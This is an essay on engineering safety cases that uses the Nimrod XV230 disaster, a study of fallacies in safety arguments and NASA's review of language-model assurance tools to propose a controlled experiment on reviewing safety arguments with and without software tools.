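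The hazard log listed the hazard that destroyed XV230 as H73. A duct at about 400 degrees ran through a compartment low in the fuselage where fuel could collect. The manufacturers created this danger in stages, starting when Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected a further hot duct in about 1979 and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached the duct.

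BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", with work on them unfinished, and 30 per cent "Unclassified", without a risk category. H73 was both, so the share of hazards with something missing was at least 40 per cent but less than 70. Many of these had only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left Open or Unclassified, and gave the impression that it had finished the job.

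The project team then assessed the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without enough supervision, and nobody on the team read BAE Systems' reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that everyone assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. Budget pressure also contributed, as the part of the ministry responsible for supporting aircraft was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. A former senior RAF officer told the review that by 2004 officers who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of the budget, whereas earlier they had to be on top of airworthiness.

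### What the four checks would have found

A consistency check would have exposed the unfinished work at the handover. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log* identifies Cassandra, a database based on Microsoft Access, as the standard hazard log for British defence projects. Haddon-Cave's summary doesn't name the software that the Nimrod team used, and his criticisms there are of people and organisations. Any database with a status field can list the open hazards in seconds, and that list would have contradicted the impression that the work was complete. If a tool like AdvoCATE had built an argument from the log, H73 would have been a goal with no support, which structural checks detect.

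Neither check would have helped once the project team had rated H73 "Tolerable", because the log and the argument would then have agreed. Finding the mistake at that stage required an evidence check, in which somebody who knew the aircraft asked what kept fuel away from the duct. The rupture of a hot duct in another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, was a good reason to ask. A tool that connected incident reports to hazards could have reopened H73 if someone had linked the XV227 incident to it.

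The belief that the aircraft was safe anyway also relied on a bad inference. When work on the safety case began, the Nimrod had carried permanent refuelling equipment for only about 12 of its 30 years. Most of its record therefore came from years when it lacked this equipment, which was the most likely source of the fuel. The RAF had also begun flying the Nimrod more heavily in the late 1990s. An inference check could have tested this reasoning if someone had written it down, but people seldom put assumptions of this kind in a diagram.

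Even a simple count of open hazards might have changed the outcome. "40 per cent open" is much harder to overlook on a screen than in reports that nobody reads, and a customer who can see the log does not depend on what the contractor chooses to mention at a meeting. But a team that wants to finish can also lower the count by closing entries, just as the rating of H73 removed the warning while the danger remained.

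### Safety on paper

Haddon-Cave found similar problems in a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists twelve of them, including excessive length, obscure language and too little involvement of the people who operate the equipment. Haddon-Cave complained about consultants who might never have seen the aircraft but produced large amounts of paperwork, including "outsized GSN charts". Auditors tended to examine how a team had produced the safety case rather than whether it was any good. Software that generates GSN would make outsized charts much easier to produce, so on its own it could make this problem worse.

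Haddon-Cave recommended calling safety cases "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and having the ministry write them itself with help from front-line staff. In his 2013 speech to an oil industry conference, he said that safety cases should aid thinking, and warned organisations that use contractors not to outsource their thinking as well. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) took the same lessons to the nuclear industry.

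The British military's current manual on safety cases for aircraft, *MASSC*, follows this advice. It includes a long worked example of an argument that an aircraft is being operated safely. The diagram was made in PowerPoint and does not strictly follow GSN, because the manual treats the thinking behind an argument as more important than the drawing. One step in the example claims that all aircrew are either qualified or under instruction from qualified instructors. This is true, and a unit can support it with records. It replaces the more obvious claim that all aircrew are qualified, which is false in any unit that trains people. A tool filling in a pattern would probably have produced the more obvious claim, and a structural check would have accepted it.

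Treating the safety case as paperwork is still a recognised failing. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that people who see the task as producing a document tend to write it after the design is complete. By then they are under pressure to show that the system is safe, and they look for evidence that it is.

Critics have also questioned the whole method. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite work by Leveson and by Steinzor on the lack of evidence that safety cases help regulators. In a review of Leveson's paper, which the US Chemical Safety Board published, Wilkinson replied that she had not shown that safety cases fail and had given the Nimrod too much space. Wilkinson is right that one disaster cannot show how often the method fails, especially when the man who investigated it thought a better safety case would have saved the aircraft. But supporters also lack evidence. *Safety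 Cases: An Impending Crisis?* found a lot of research on how to structure, review, formalise and generate safety cases, and very little on whether they work. It proposes collecting supporters' claims about the method and testing each one.

### Two reviewers and three real arguments

The best direct evidence about faults in real safety arguments is still a small 2006 study, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, which Graydon later used to argue against formal logic. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without expert knowledge of the systems could follow. Two of the researchers read all three separately, marked reasoning they thought was faulty, and then met to agree on which comments were justified.

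The first argument concerned reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace, the second burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and the third managing European airspace as a whole. The numbers of findings shared by both reviewers can be calculated from the published totals.

| Safety argument | What they reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
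| Vertical separation | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 pages of prose | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 33 pages | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

The most common fault was to support a claim with evidence about something else. For example, the argument about vertical separation includes a claim that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. Four smaller claims support it, but three of them are only that parts of the training have been specified, which doesn't show that the specifications are right. A program would find nothing wrong with the diagram, because every box has something beneath it.

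The whole-airspace argument is divided into claims that each region of Europe is safe. It omits handovers of aircraft between controllers in adjacent regions, a gap that both reviewers noticed. A sideclaim in the style of Assurance 2.0 would have required the author to justify the division.

The two reviewers had only 8 of the 45 faults, or 18 per cent, in common. One faulty inference occurred 15 times in the first argument, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. Counting it as a single fault leaves 31, of which A found 24, B found 12 and both found five, or 16 per cent. The repetition therefore does not explain the low agreement. Each reviewer missed many faults that the other found, and differences of opinion do not fully explain this, because the two accepted all 45 as faults after discussion. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that A found a wider variety of faults because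 A had more training in logic.

Biologists estimate animal populations with a calculation that, applied to these figures, gives 24 × 12 / 5, or about 58 distinct faults. By that estimate, the two reviewers together missed 27, nearly half. The estimate is very rough because the reviewers had only five faults in common, but it suggests that a single careful reading of a safety argument misses many faults.

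The table is also not reliable evidence that GSN leads to worse arguments than prose. The reviewers found 43 faults in 11 pages of GSN and two in 22 pages of prose, but the arguments were about different systems and both airspace studies were preliminary. The GSN for vertical separation was an appendix to a longer document, so some of the missing reasons may have been in the text. And a diagram may make bad reasoning easier to see, in which case a higher count would be an advantage of the notation. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to present the same argument in GSN to some reviewers and in prose to others.

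Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers from their own findings and five existing lists. They left out deliberate deception, which they assumed safety arguments do not contain, and wishful thinking, which they thought very unlikely to appear explicitly. Haddon-Cave found something close to both in the Nimrod's history. A reviewer with only the argument to read could not easily have detected either, whatever list or tool they used.

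### The missing comparison

Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would review a set of arguments and mark the fallacious ones. Only one group would have the list of fallacies. A trial like this could also measure the effect of GSN or of a tool, but none of the tool studies in the earlier sections used one. Wei and colleagues came closest with their timings for ACME, but they did not assess the quality of the arguments.

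These studies therefore provide no effect size for how much better or worse an argument becomes when people write or review it with a tool, which is the most important question. The hours that ACME saved are a good reason to try such tools, but they are not evidence of quality, because a team can also save time by giving an argument less thought.

Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, proposed using software to look for the fallacies, since manual review needs expensive experts. The low agreement between Greenwell's reviewers supports this idea, because even an unreliable program could notice faults that a person had missed. The low agreement also makes such a program hard to evaluate. If researchers had used reviewer B's list as the correct answers, a program that found everything on reviewer A's list would have scored poorly.

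### NASA's review of the language-model studies

Graydon and Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center apply this kind of doubt to language models in their 2025 slides, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They found 14 works on the subject, comprising four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. Seven proposed using the models to generate arguments or parts of them, six to generate defeaters, and four to translate arguments into formal language, with some proposing more than one use. Twelve gave better results as a motive, and six gave lower cost. Only eight included a study of whether the idea worked.

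Graydon and Lehman divide these studies into three kinds. One kind, the knowledge check, appears in four works and tests what a model knows about the notation. One group asked 13 factual questions, such as how many kinds of element a goal structure has, and set six small drawing tasks. The answers are in manuals on the internet, so a good score shows little more than that the model was trained on them. Knowing the notation is also a small part of making a safety case. Graydon and Lehman insist that a safety argument is not a big tree, and illustrate the point with a picture of an aeroplane captioned, after Magritte, as not being an aeroplane.

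Six works used replication checks, which are comparisons with human-written text like those Odu and colleagues made in their pattern experiments. Comparative studies use similar measurements to find which model or prompt does best. Their results can help a developer choose between models but cannot show that any of them is good enough.

They object mostly to replication. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might be repeating text from that data. The examples were also small, and they leave out most of what an aircraft developer must do to satisfy the long standards on system development, safety assessment, software and hardware. Finally, nobody had shown that the examples were worth copying. Greenwell's results strongly support this last objection, since a model that reproduced the vertical separation argument perfectly would have reproduced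 all 29 of its fallacies.

Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence that language models have an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any field. That was a fair reading of the studies, but the tests were too weak to show that the models lack this ability. They also argue that language models produce text regardless of whether it is true. Their example is Google's AI summary for a search on safety cases for PES (presumably programmable electronic systems), which was about personal protective equipment such as masks and gloves. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, and plausible mistakes are a greater concern than this one, which an engineer would notice immediately.

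Later work answers some of the objections. In the 2026 study of a wildfire monitor, the product was real and the model worked from a company's confidential documents, which are unlikely to have been in its training data. The practitioners in Viger's user study judged the model's suggestions while working on their own assurance cases, without any reference text to match. But neither study had a comparison group, and neither measured how well the people and the tool performed together, which Graydon and Lehman consider most important.

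### Supervising is a different task

When a model writes the argument, the engineer's job changes from working out why the system is safe to checking the model's explanation. Graydon and Lehman ask how well people do this. They also argue that the thinking is the hard part of a safety argument and that no tool can automate it. Automation could even make the thinking harder to do well and more tempting to skip, because the engineer starts with a finished document and has a deadline to meet. They list 14 questions that researchers should answer, including whether people would still notice evidence against a claim, whether they would look for more evidence when they need it, and how the total cost of certification would change.

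The Nimrod case gives some support to this warning. The project team and QinetiQ had to check an argument that someone else had written, and they did it badly. The parallel is imperfect, since BAE Systems also gave a misleading impression of the work, and a model that can answer questions about its draft might be easier to supervise than a contractor. But the pressures that kept people from reading those reports would also apply to machine-written reports, which can be produced in far greater numbers.

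Graydon and Lehman also doubt that tools will cut costs much, because if most of the effort goes into gathering data and thinking, automating the typing can save only a small part of it. They probably underestimate the clerical work. A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents, and somebody has to keep those references up to date. Most of the time ACME saved was on this sort of work.

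Bloomfield is more hopeful. He notes that people already struggle to produce good assurance cases, and he thinks some of this struggle is valuable. British nuclear regulators treat the safety case as a way for an operator to demonstrate understanding of its plant, and engineers gain that understanding by working through the argument. A team can do without the effort of handling long, complicated documents. Some people also struggle and still produce a bad safety case, as happened with the Nimrod. It therefore matters which effort a tool removes.

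The Synthesis Assistant, developed by Bloomfield's group, is an attempt to remove routine work from building and reviewing an assurance case. Engineers supply the top claim, the system's structure, the evidence, possible defeaters and a set of "theories", which are reusable rules for breaking down a particular type of claim. The program assembles the argument and reports any evidence or components it has not used. Reviewers can then concentrate on whether the theories are valid and apply to the system. Bloomfield calls the rest "knitting". This is similar to reviewing a pattern in AdvoCATE instead of every argument generated from it. He acknowledges that the theories are hard to understand and that no one has yet studied how reviewers would cope with them.

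Bloomfield also had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro look for defeaters in the report of an engineering project called HARDENS. Their lists covered similar main risks, such as unsound tools and incomplete requirements, but differed in detail. Gemini included doubts about the assurance case's logic, while ChatGPT raised the possibility that the verification tools would give people false confidence. Neither found the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, although they found its general class. He thought the exchange had helped his understanding, but he also found it "somewhat addictive" and warned that it can displace thinking and bury the main issues under a long list.

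Although their titles suggest more disagreement, Bloomfield and the NASA pair all think that the purpose of building an assurance case is understanding, and they all want experiments. Bloomfield expects that engineers will one day have to justify not using AI, as they now have to justify using it. Nobody has yet reported the results needed to decide whether they should.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

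A decisive experiment would plant known faults in realistic safety arguments and have practising reviewers assess the arguments with and without a tool. The arguments should be unpublished, so that no language model has been trained on them, and should come with the hazard logs, requirements and test reports that a real reviewer would have. People with no stake in the tool should choose the faults, preferably copying ones from real projects. For example, a hazard could be rated "Tolerable" although the drawings show a fuel pipe above a hot duct. Another argument could divide an airspace into regions and omit the handovers between them.

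Each reviewer would spend four hours on each of two arguments, one with the tool and one without. Half would start with the tool, and each argument would appear equally often in both conditions, so that neither practice nor an easy argument could favour one condition. The reviewers would train with the tool beforehand and would not know how many faults to expect. Some of the arguments should have no dangerous fault, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to do very well. A panel that did not know which reviews had used the tool would judge any findings the experimenters had not planned for and count the false alarms.

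Researchers would need to count the kinds of fault separately. These invented results for an average reviewer show why:

| Kind of fault | Planted | Found without the tool | Found with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Consistency | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Inference | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Evidence | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 9 | 11 |

The tool raises the number of faults found per hour from 2.25 to 2.75, an increase of 22 per cent, but reviewers who use it find only two of the ten inference and evidence faults, compared with four without it. They may have taken a clean report from the tool as a sign that the argument was sound. If the missed faults include the hot duct, the tool has made the aircraft more dangerous. It is just as possible that reviewers would find more inference and evidence faults with a tool, because it would deal with the mechanical faults and leave them more time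 for the others.

The experiment would not have to be enormous. Suppose the researchers want to detect an average change of one in the number of inference and evidence faults that a reviewer finds, and the change varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 2. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 1² ≈ 31

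reviewers, or a few more to allow for the small sample and for people who drop out. At eight hours each, 32 reviewers would spend 256 hours, which is about a month and a half of one person's work. The outside review of DeepMind's scheming safety case took four person-months. Preparing the arguments would probably take longer than reviewing them.

False reassurance should be measured separately, and the important figure is the share of dangerous cases that reviewers accept. At the end of each review, the reviewer should decide whether to accept the safety case and state how confident they are in that decision. The share accepted is harder to measure than the number of faults, because each review gives only one yes or no. If the tool raised that share from 20 to 40 per cent, a comparison of two separate groups would need about 80 reviewers in each to detect the increase reliably. A smaller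 experiment could still compare reviewers' confidence in the dangerous cases they wrongly accepted.

Another group should use a checklist, such as Greenwell's 33 fallacies, because a printed list costs almost nothing. If the checklist helped as much as a language model did, the model would be worth using only if it saved time.

Tools that write arguments need a different test, because their users might produce a good document without learning much about their system. Teams could develop a safety case for the same system, some with the tool and some without, and independent assessors could rate the results without knowing which teams had used it. The researchers would then take the documents away and test how well each team understood the system by posing a problem missing from the hazard log, such as fuel leaking onto a duct.
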